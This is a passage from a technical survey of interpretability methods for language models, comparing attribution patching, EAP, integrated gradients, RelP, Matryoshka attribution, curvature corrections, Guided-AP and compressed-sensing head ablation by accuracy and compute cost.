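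(u(x′) − u(x)) · ∂L/∂(input to v)

The two forward passes give the first factor for every u, and one backward pass gives the second for every v. EAP then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as the circuit.

EAP was tested on three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. On two of them, it recovered the known circuit better than ACDC, a slower method that tests edges with exact patches. On the third, one version of ACDC did better.

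The individual scores were much less accurate than these results suggest. On one task, completing documentation for Python functions, the scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The slope of the best-fit line was 0.53, and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. When they gradually moved the edge's value from the original to the contrasting one for the worst outliers, the metric changed quickly at first and then leveled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect. This is the opposite of the saturation example, where the initial slope was too small.

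That was an early result on a small model, and later methods are more accurate. The result also shows that a method can find most of the right edges while getting the size of their effects wrong.

### Averaging gradients along a path

If the gradient at one end of the path is misleading, the researcher can average the gradients at several points along it, a technique called integrated gradients. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which divides the path into m equal steps and uses the average gradient in place of the gradient at the original prompt.

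In the attention example, a researcher who takes five steps from z = −2 to z = 6 measures the slope at −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6. The average slope is 0.97, which gives an estimate of −7.8. The single gradient gave −0.2, and the exact effect is −8.8. More steps would bring the estimate as close to the exact effect as the researcher wants.

EAP-IG applies this idea to edges. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare two versions:

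- EAP-IG-inputs blends the two prompts at the model's input and runs the whole model on each blend. With the usual five steps, it needs about five times as many passes as a single gradient estimate.
- EAP-IG-activations blends activations inside the model, one layer at a time. It needs five steps for every layer, so a 12-layer model takes about 60.

The version that needs less compute blends the inputs, which changes all the components together. Each gradient is therefore measured while the other components have changed too, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to approach the effect of patching one edge alone, even with a very large number of steps. This problem doesn't appear in the one-variable example.

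Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is generally zero only at the unpatched end of the path.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the cost of a single backward pass but changes the rules for calculating it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs:

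estimate = (n(x′) − n(x)) · propagation coefficient

The rules treat some parts of the calculation as constants. For example, many transformers use the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that increases with x. An ordinary gradient accounts for changes in both x and Φ(x). RelP holds Φ(x) fixed, so the coefficient is Φ(x).

Suppose x is −0.75 on the original prompt and 2 on the contrasting one. GELU is almost flat at −0.75, so the gradient predicts a change of only 0.002 in its output. RelP predicts 2.75 × 0.227, or 0.62. The true change is 2.12, so RelP still greatly underestimates it, but doesn't make the input look irrelevant as the gradient does.

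Layer normalization rescales the residual stream before it enters each component, and RelP uses a similar rule here that treats the scaling factor as a constant. Models that multiply two signals need another rule, so a researcher has to adapt RelP to each architecture.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They used 100 prompt pairs and eight models, and calculated the correlation between each method's estimates and the exact patching effects. The table shows four of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

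| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching did no better than guessing, with a correlation of 0.006, while RelP reached 0.956. Across the eight models, RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both methods did well.

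RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. One model isn't enough to tell whether size was the cause, but the GPT-2 results may not carry over to larger models. All of these results also come from a single task.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that the small model Pythia-70M uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. The circuits found with RelP reproduced the model's behavior about as well as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, and finding them took much less computation.

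The main options cost roughly the following, where N is the number of components and L is the number of layers:

| Method | Passes per prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | N + 2 forward |
| Attribution patching, EAP or RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Attention repair | Adds less than 2 forward |
| GradDrop | Adds L backward, or (L + 1)/2 with reuse |
| EAP-IG-inputs, five steps | About 5 forward, 5 backward |
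| EAP-IG-activations, five steps | About 5L forward, 5L backward |

### Which methods lead

The answer depends on whether the researcher wants accurate estimates of single patches or a good circuit. There is strong evidence that RelP estimates single patches accurately, at least on smaller models. For finding circuits, the best source of comparisons is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues, which covers four tasks and four language models.

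MIB keeps the highest-scoring edges as a circuit and patches all the others with their values on a contrasting prompt. It then calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything patched. Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the empty one and 1 if it matches the full model. MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve.

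Two scores summarize the curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so the best score is 0. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. A circuit scores well on CMD if it behaves like the full model and on CPR if it does the task well, even if it outperforms the full model.

The table shows CMD for several methods. The last column averages all 11 combinations of model and task in the main comparison.

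| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

EAP-IG-inputs had the best average on both CMD and CPR, but its advantage over plain EAP on CMD was small and came mostly from one case, IOI on Qwen-2.5. Plain EAP takes about a fifth as many passes, so a researcher with a tight budget may reasonably prefer it.

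Surprisingly, exact edge patching was best on GPT-2 Small but far worse than the gradient methods on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit. On that model, exact patching did worse than random scores at distinguishing the circuit's edges from the rest, while EAP and both versions of EAP-IG did well.

They offer two possible explanations for why the gradient methods did better than exact patching. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, which makes its averages noisier. It also measures each edge alone, although building a circuit means patching thousands of edges together. The gradient methods share this second weakness, so it can't by itself explain their better results. An estimate that matches exact patches more closely won't necessarily produce a better circuit.

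The method that has since overtaken EAP-IG on MIB doesn't try to estimate single patches at all. Matryoshka attribution, introduced by Arora and colleagues, learns a score for every component or edge through repeated trials:

1. Choose at random how many components to keep.
2. Turn the current scores into a soft mask, which gives each component a value between 0 (fully patched) and 1 (left alone). The values add up to the number chosen in step 1.
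3. Run the model with each component partly patched, as the mask specifies.
4. Use a backward pass to adjust the scores so that the kept components preserve the behavior better.

The number of components changes from trial to trial, so a single set of scores has to work for both small and large circuits. For heads and MLPs, training used 500 prompt pairs, with one backward pass per pair.

With the simplest training rule, the method's first update gives scores that are, on average, nearly proportional to a form of integrated gradients that weights the middle of the path most. Later updates depend on the mask learned so far, so the scores can reflect how components work together.

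When Arora and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, Matryoshka attribution led MIB's public leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It was ahead by at least 46% on every combination of model and task.

This is a large lead on CPR, but a high CPR doesn't mean that a circuit closely resembles the model. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favored the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, probably because they left out components that lower the model's preference for that answer. That excess would count as an error under CMD.

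Another weakness of CPR, as Arora and colleagues point out, is that large circuits dominate it. A random ranking scores about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows from half of the model to all of it. They therefore propose a measure, compactness, that gives more weight to small circuits and counts how often the circuit's output still favors the right answer. On compactness, the standard version of Matryoshka attribution beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on component type. A version trained more often on small circuits beat integrated gradients on compactness but had a lower CPR.

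A comparison with the rankings from Matryoshka attribution also supports the RelP results. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to Matryoshka attribution but ranked MLPs differently, and MLPs are where attribution patching had done worst in GPT-2. Exact patching and a relevance method related to RelP gave rankings closer to those from Matryoshka attribution.

All these methods need a contrasting prompt for each original prompt, and a poor choice of contrast can change the circuit they find. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement with spectral circuit analysis, which uses gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations and compares them across paraphrases of the same prompts. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions that these gradients share within each layer. A head scores highly if the gradients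 in its layer are consistent across prompts and the head accounts for a large share of those directions.

Spectral circuit analysis was tested on 12 tasks, using 100 prompts per task with five paraphrases each, or 500 gradient calculations per task. The main measure is how quickly the metric moves from its value with no heads patched to its value with all of them patched when the top-ranked heads are patched together. On the six tasks in the main comparison for GPT-2 Small, spectral circuit analysis did about as well as EAP and EAP-IG or better. On four of them, it beat both at choosing the first ten heads. For IOI, the top ten heads chosen by spectral circuit analysis and by EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand.

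These results make spectral circuit analysis a good option when matched prompts are hard to write. They don't show that it would rank first on MIB, because the tests used a different measure and two models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Its scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a head helps or hinders the behavior. Researchers who need to know that still have to patch the head or use a signed estimate such as attribution patching.

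## Dividing a budget between gradient estimates and exact patches

Attribution patching gives a researcher a rough estimate of every component's effect, but the researcher can usually run exact patches on only a small fraction of the components. Exact patches can replace doubtful estimates and show how far off the remaining estimates are likely to be. The best use of these patches depends on whether the researcher wants to find the few most important components or measure the effects of all of them.

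### Checking from the top down

Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. The researcher ranks the components by the absolute size of their estimates, then patches them exactly from the top down. The exact patches reveal any estimate that was much too large, but a component whose estimate is much too small may rank so low that the researcher never patches it.

To measure this risk, Kramár and colleagues counted the passes needed to reach all K components with the largest true effects. An oracle that knew the right order would need K patches. Suppose four of the true top five components are at the top of the estimated ranking and the fifth is 400th. Finding all five then takes 400 patches plus the passes for the estimates, compared with five for the oracle.

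They then averaged the ratio of each method's compute to the oracle's over many values of K, weighted so that large values of K did not dominate. By this measure, attribution patching beat alternatives such as patching components in random order or in groups. GradDrop, the repair for canceling effects, scored worse because its extra backward passes use compute before any checking starts. It still helped on prompts where a canceled effect would otherwise have ranked far down the list.

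### Bounding the effects that remain

When the researcher stops checking, an important component may still be among those left unpatched. Kramár and colleagues give a statistical test that limits how large its effect could be:

1. Draw a random subset of the components, including each one with a small probability, such as 1%.
2. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the effect.
3. Repeat many times. For each unchecked component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't.

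If effects roughly add up, the difference between the two averages estimates the component's own effect. The test then asks whether the data rule out a true effect of size θ or more. Most statistical tests start by assuming that there is no effect, but this one starts by assuming a large effect and looks for evidence against it. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |a₊ − a₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

where a, s and n are the average, standard deviation and number of subsets, with (+) and without (−) the component.

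Suppose the researcher draws 10,000 subsets and about 100 contain a particular head. The average effect is 0.30 with the head and 0.25 without it, and both standard deviations are 0.4. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. The upper 99% confidence limit on the difference is about 0.145. Drawing four times as many subsets would lower that limit to about 0.10.

The bound for all the unchecked components together is the largest of their individual limits. It needs no correction for testing thousands of components. If one of them has an effect of at least θ, the test is wrong only if that component passes, which has at most a 1% chance however many others there are. Adding components does loosen the bound, though, because some will show large differences by chance.

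The test assumes that the averages are unbiased and approximately normal. If the joint effect of two components differs from the sum of their separate effects, this interaction biases the estimates. The bias for a component is the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With an inclusion probability of 1% and interactions that sum to 2, the bias is 0.02. Smaller subsets reduce the bias, but the researcher needs more of them because each component appears in a smaller fraction.

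Kramár and colleagues tried the test on Pythia-12B after setting aside the 1,024 components with the largest estimates. In one case, a remaining component had a large effect, and the bound settled near the size of that effect fairly early. In another, none did, and the bound kept falling as they drew more subsets.

The test is especially efficient for a whole family of prompts, because each subset can use a different prompt pair. Checking 1,024 components exactly on 120 prompt pairs takes 122,880 patches, while the number of random subsets doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. Kramár and colleagues suggest skipping the test if missing a component would do little harm.

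### Calculating the error from curvature

Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes in a straight line as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the attribution error from how sharply that line curves. If δ is the change in the activation, then

attribution error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. The first term is the curvature in the direction of the patch. The remainder grows at most as the cube of the size of δ, so it matters most for large patches.

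The full Hessian would be enormous, but the formula needs only its product with δ, called a Hessian-vector product. The researcher computes the gradient with an ordinary backward pass, takes its dot product with δ, and runs a second backward pass to differentiate the result, which gives Hδ. Half the dot product of δ and Hδ is the correction to add to the attribution patching estimate.

In the earlier example of saturated attention, the exact effect was −8.8 and the gradient estimate was −0.2. Adding the curvature term of −0.8 gives −1.0, which is still far too small in magnitude. The remainder is large because the metric curves little at the starting point and drops steeply only later.

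Dividing the patch into K equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at the start of each reduces the error. In this example, four steps give −9.5 and eight give −8.9. Zhang and Wang prove that the bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K².

They tested the method on attention heads in several models. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

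| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual completion, even five steps removed only a small part of the error. The multi-step estimate should approach the exact effect as the number of steps K grows, so either five steps were far too few or something besides curvature contributed to these errors.

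### Flagging unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score is

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 × |attribution patching estimate|)

Despite its name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. A score near 0 means correcting for curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. The saturated attention example scores about 4.

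One head in GPT-2 Small shows how the reliability score can help. On IOI, the head had the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.77, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so someone checking only the top 20 would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the one-step correction raised its estimated effect to 0.40 and its rank to 12th.

As a general warning of large errors, the score is sensitive but not precise. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, where a small denominator can make it misleading.

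The proposed workflow is to estimate every effect with attribution patching, flag the components with high scores, and correct only their estimates. On GPT-2 Small, correcting the estimates for components with scores above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every estimate, with 28% of the compute.

That 28% can't include a separate Hessian-vector product to score each component, however, because the score and the one-step correction use the same product. Once a component's score is calculated, correcting its estimate takes one addition. Flagging saves computation only when the next step requires more computation than that, as a multi-step correction or an exact patch does.

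### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that most attribution error comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Using the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimates gave errors of over 750%, far worse than no correction.

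The attention-head experiments patch a head's output, so any curvature has to come from later in the network.

The evidence is weaker for MLP neurons. The local correction was ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z is its input. This correction omits how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric, so it could fail badly even if all the error were local.

In the same paper, attribution patching on Pythia-410M had a median error of 35% when it used the gradient at the neuron's input and 4% when it used the gradient at the output. Patching either one has the same effect on the rest of the network, so the activation function seems to account for most of the difference. Researchers can avoid much of this error without extra computation by using the gradient at the output, as Kramár and colleagues did.

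### When a correction costs more than a patch

Zhang and Wang compare the compute needed for their Hessian method with that needed for integrated gradients applied to one head at a time. On IOI in Pythia-410M, with 10 backward passes per head, their five-step correction had an error of 18.0% and integrated gradients had an error of 17.3%. With 35 passes, the error of integrated gradients was 18.5%, so the Hessian method's lower error than the 35-pass version isn't good evidence that it is more efficient. With 10 passes each, the two methods tied on seven of nine tasks, and the Hessian method did better on the other two.

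Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten-step integrated gradients takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task and consider it infeasible.

Exact patching is a more useful comparison when compute is limited. Patching measures a head's effect exactly with one forward pass, while correcting the estimate for a single head takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Correcting heads one at a time therefore takes more compute than patching them and is less accurate.

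The correction takes little compute only if one Hessian-vector product is used for all components at once. Zhang and Wang report that correcting all components this way on Pythia-410M takes 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. But δ then covers every component, so the correction for each one also includes its interactions with all the others.

Those interactions can be much larger than the component's own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that on IOI in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio of interactions to curvature rose from about 6 with 32 heads to 77 with all 1,152.

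### Learning the error from a small sample

In the same paper, published in October 2026, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Guided-AP, which learns about the error from exact patches. It relies on the fact that many components' attribution errors on a given prompt have the same sign. With a budget of 256 exact patches for one layer, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
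2. Rank the components by the absolute size of their estimates and divide the ranking into eight equal groups.
3. Choose eight components at random from each group and patch these 64 exactly.
4. Find the median of their 64 attribution errors.
5. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest remaining estimates.
6. Use the exact effects for the 256 patched components, and add the median error to every other estimate.

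The following example has nine components and a budget of five patches. The researcher doesn't know a component's error until they patch it.

| Component | Estimate | Exact effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| F | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| G | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| H | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
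| I | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |

Checking from the top down would patch A to E and leave errors totaling 0.8 on F, G, H and I. Guided-AP first samples one component from each group of three, say C, E and I. Their errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so the median is 0.2. It spends the last two patches on A and B, then adds 0.2 to the estimates for D, F, G and H, which reduces the errors on those four to 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0, a total of 0.2.

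This works only because the errors share a sign. If the errors on F and H were −0.2 instead, adding 0.2 would double them and bring the total error to 1.0, while top-down checking would still leave 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off as an equation:

reduction in total error = gain from the best possible shift − loss from estimating that shift − loss from checking fewer large estimates

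In their tests on Gemma-2-9B, the estimated shift captured 96% to 97% of the best shift's benefit, so a sample of 64 was large enough. A sample of 32 did about as well.

The sample must represent the components that remain unpatched. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings. Dividing the components into groups mattered much less, since a plain random sample did just as well on Gemma. The median worked better than the mean in all nine settings because a few very large errors can distort a mean.

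### Results on single prompts

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on MLP neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons per layer and 100 prompts for each of three tasks. Guided-AP's average error was lower than that of top-down checking with the same running time, by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover only 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

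A separate comparison on 30 prompts per task also included the Hessian correction and integrated gradients. The table shows the results for IOI on Gemma-2-9B, with the total error as a percentage of the total size of the exact effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Top-down checking | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| One-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
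| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Eight-step integrated gradients for 256 neurons | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Exact patches of all neurons | 0 | 125.2 |

The five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons took longer than exact patches of all 14,336. These timings depend on implementation, but the gap is large enough to favor exact patches for measuring components one at a time.

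The table also shows that the errors were already small. Guided-AP reduced the error in attribution patching by about a third, from 1.5% to 1.0%. Someone who only wants to find the most important neurons gains little, because both Guided-AP and top-down checking found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

Whether the sample saves time overall therefore depends on the accuracy required. In the main tests on Gemma, plain attribution patching had an error below 2% on all three tasks. On subject-verb agreement, checking 32 neurons brought the error below 1% in about a third of the time Guided-AP took. On IOI, getting below 1% took 2,416 checks, and Guided-AP got there 7.9 times faster. On factual completion, Guided-AP reduced the error only to 1.2%.

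### Correcting averages over many prompts

Researchers often want a component's average effect over many prompts of the same kind, and Guided-AP has a second version for this. A component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so this version uses exact patches on some calibration prompts to calculate each measured component's average error. It then adds that error to the component's average estimate on new prompts, which need no exact patches.

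Zhang and colleagues tested this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,600 exact patches spread over 50 calibration prompts. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error in average effects on 100 new prompts by 75% for Qwen3-8B and 79% for Qwen2.5-7B. These reductions are relative to uncorrected averages, not to top-down checking, so they aren't comparable with the 17% to 26% on single prompts. The calibration patches covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, and the other heads kept their original estimates.

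The result did not carry over to the other two tasks. The correction did not clearly help on subject-verb agreement, and on IOI it increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. This is probably because the method patches the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt. It therefore measures many heads only on prompts where their estimates are unusually large, and the estimation errors on those prompts may not be typical.

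Calibration also takes time. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues calculate that an analysis must cover about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for that time. For an analysis of 100 prompts, using the same time for top-down checking was better in every setting.

### Size for checking, sign for correcting

A researcher can also use past errors to choose which components to patch on each new prompt. This choice depends on how much a component's error varies across prompts, whereas a correction uses only the average error. Suppose one head's error is +2 on half of the prompts and −2 on the other half. Its average error is zero, so a constant correction would not help, but every estimate is off by 2, so an exact patch is very useful. If another head's error is always +0.5, adding 0.5 fixes the estimate on every prompt and an exact patch is unnecessary.

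The best components to check are therefore those with the largest expected errors after correction, whether positive or negative. Zhang and colleagues prove that a correction to an average improves the estimate exactly when it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is +0.3, any correction between 0 and +0.6 improves the estimate, but even a small correction of −0.1 makes it worse.

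The best data for learning the errors can depend on whether they are used to choose checks or to correct averages. Zhang and colleagues also tried learning the errors from Hessian-vector products on the calibration prompts. These give a noisy measure of every head's curvature, while the exact patches covered only some heads. On factual completion, with 128 checks per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, using Hessian-vector products to choose checks reduced the error by 31% to 35% compared with top-down checking on the same total budget. Choosing checks from past exact patches made almost no difference. For correcting averages on the same task, the exact patches reduced the error by 75% to 79%, compared with 46% for Hessian-vector products.

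Learning which components to check takes even more prompts to break even than correcting averages does. With 16 checks per prompt, it broke even after 1,900 to 24,000 prompts in the settings where learning helped. At 1,000 prompts, top-down checking was clearly better than learned selection in 108 of 120 comparisons and clearly worse in none.

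## Ablating many components at once

Exact patching tests one component at a time, so most of the tests go to components that don't matter. A researcher can instead ablate many components in the same evaluation, then work out which ones caused the damage. This needs no gradients, so it also works with measures that lack a useful one, such as the share of math problems a model answers correctly.

### The fewest tests that could work

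Suppose that five of a model's 1,024 attention heads are important for a task and the rest have no effect on it. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five heads from 1,024, so identifying the right set takes about 43 bits of information. A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit, so the researcher needs at least 43 tests, even without noise. (Strictly, the minimum is 44, because 43 yes-or-no results have only 8.8 trillion combinations.)

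A graded score can carry more information. Accuracy on 100 questions has 101 possible values, or up to 6.7 bits, so the same argument rules out only plans with fewer than seven evaluations. Real evaluations carry much less, because most scores are close together and some of the variation is noise.

Group testing theory covers the yes-or-no case. A laboratory looking for a rare infection can mix blood samples from many people and test the mixture, and a negative result clears all of them. If only one head were important, ten tests based on the binary labels of a separating system would identify it. For k important components among N, the number of tests grows roughly as k log(N/k). With five important heads, doubling the number of heads in the model therefore adds only a few tests.

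A yes-or-no test gives a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. With five important heads, that means ablating about 132 heads at a time. Smaller masks usually miss all five, so their results are more predictable and the researcher needs more of them. The table gives lower bounds for a fixed design:

| Heads ablated per mask | Chance of including an important head | Fewest yes-or-no tests |
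|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 968 |
| 10 | 5% | 156 |
| 20 | 9% | 96 |
| 132 | 50% | 44 |

The bounds assume that ablating unimportant heads does no harm. In a real language model, removing 132 heads at random would probably ruin performance even if the important ones were left in, so researchers use smaller masks.

### Finding heads with sparse regression

Compressed sensing applies the same idea to graded scores. It assumes that only a few components have large effects and that their effects add up. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, use it to find the heads that a model needs for a task:

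1. Choose about 100 questions that test the task.
2. Create a set of masks, each listing a few heads to ablate.
3. For each mask, set the outputs of its heads to zero and measure the model's accuracy on the questions.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from the list of ablated heads.
5. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, ablate them together, and measure the damage on the full dataset.

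The linear model is

y = β₀ + Φx + ε

where y lists the accuracies, β₀ is the accuracy with no heads ablated, and x lists the effect of ablating each head. Φ is a table with a row for each mask and a column for each head, containing 1 if the mask ablates the head and 0 if it doesn't. The error term ε absorbs noise and any interactions between heads.

With 100 masks and 1,024 heads, infinitely many values of x fit the data. The Lasso, a form of regression that favors solutions with few nonzero effects, chooses the one that minimizes

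(1/2M) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where M is the number of masks. The first term measures how badly the model fits, and the second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute effects. Suppose that ablating heads A and B together lowers accuracy by 30 points, and so does ablating A and C. Either A has an effect of 30 points, or B and C each do. Both explanations fit equally well, but the effects add up to 30 in one and 60 in the other, so the Lasso attributes the damage to A.

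Bair and colleagues tried two ways to create the masks. Random masks ablate each head independently with a fixed probability. With 100 masks and a probability of 2%, about 136 of the 1,024 heads would never be ablated, so the regression could not estimate their effects. Balanced masks avoid this by ablating every head about the same number of times, in this case twice.

The main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which the intact model scored 78.5%. A greedy search ablates each head in turn, keeps the one that does the most damage, and repeats the search with that head already ablated. A one-shot search ablates each head once and takes the worst five. The table shows what happened when the top five heads from each method were ablated, in percentage points:

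| Method | Evaluations | Change on GSM8K | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | −55.4 | −1.3 |
| One-shot search | 1,024 | −47.9 | −2.4 |
| Random masks | 200 | −39.5 | −1.9 |
| Balanced masks | 100 | −48.4 | −1.1 |

In this comparison, 100 balanced masks did as much damage as the one-shot search but used only a tenth of the evaluations. That result was better than usual. Over three runs, accuracy fell by an average of 40.6 points with 100 masks and 52.4 points with 300. Ablating five random heads lowered accuracy by only 6 points on average.

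The count of 100 also excludes the evaluations that Bair and colleagues used to choose the number and size of the masks. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three sizes, which takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-shot search. The best settings differed between tasks, so settings chosen for one task may not work as well on another. Fixing the settings in advance avoids these extra evaluations but may select heads that matter less.

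### Similar damage from different heads

Although the damage was similar, the methods didn't find exactly the same heads. Bair and colleagues treated the one-shot ranking as correct and measured recall, the share of its top heads that balanced masks also ranked at the top:

| Masks | Recall of top 2 | Recall of top 5 | Recall of top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
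| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The damage can match because most of it comes from ablating two heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16. Ablating just those two lowers accuracy by 35 points, so any top-five list that includes both will look good, whichever heads fill the other three places. In the run that lowered accuracy by 48.4 points, balanced masks found both heads but ranked one fourth. That counts as a miss in top-two recall but makes no difference when all five are ablated.

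Bair and colleagues cite independent evidence that these two heads matter. Earlier research found that one tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic problem and the other to the second.

The one-shot ranking isn't a perfect standard either. The full greedy search chose two heads in layer 18 that were not in the one-shot top five, and ablating the heads on its list did more damage. A head can have little effect when ablated alone but a larger effect once other heads are ablated. Low recall therefore partly reflects the limits of the one-shot ranking.

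The differences between the lists matter if the goal is to explain how the model does arithmetic, because that requires knowing which heads are involved. Any list that does enough damage will work for disabling a skill.

The method works best when very few heads matter. For profanity, ablating one head reduced the number of swear words by 82%, and all four searches ranked that head first. For questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, ablating the top five heads lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. The final ablation in step 5 is an essential check because the researcher can always pick the five most negative coefficients, even if no small group of heads is responsible.

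### Estimating every component's effect

An earlier method, COAR, used joint ablations to estimate every component's effect instead of finding the top few. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) divided the language model GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a single vector of weights. They ablated 200,000 random subsets, each containing 2.5% of the components, and measured how strongly the model favored the correct next words in 1,000 short stories.

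They then fitted a separate linear model for each story to estimate every component's effect on it. To test these estimates, they ablated new random sets of components and compared the results with the sums of the estimated effects. The average correlation was 0.89 when 1% of the components were ablated, 0.85 at 2.5% and 0.83 at 5%.

This took about three masks per component, or about three times as many evaluations as ablating each component separately. The extra evaluations gave better predictions of what happens when many components are missing. In an image classifier with 22,720 components, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results of ablating 5% of the components, compared with 0.34 for predictions from separate ablations. COAR still did better when Shah and colleagues used a fifth as many masks.

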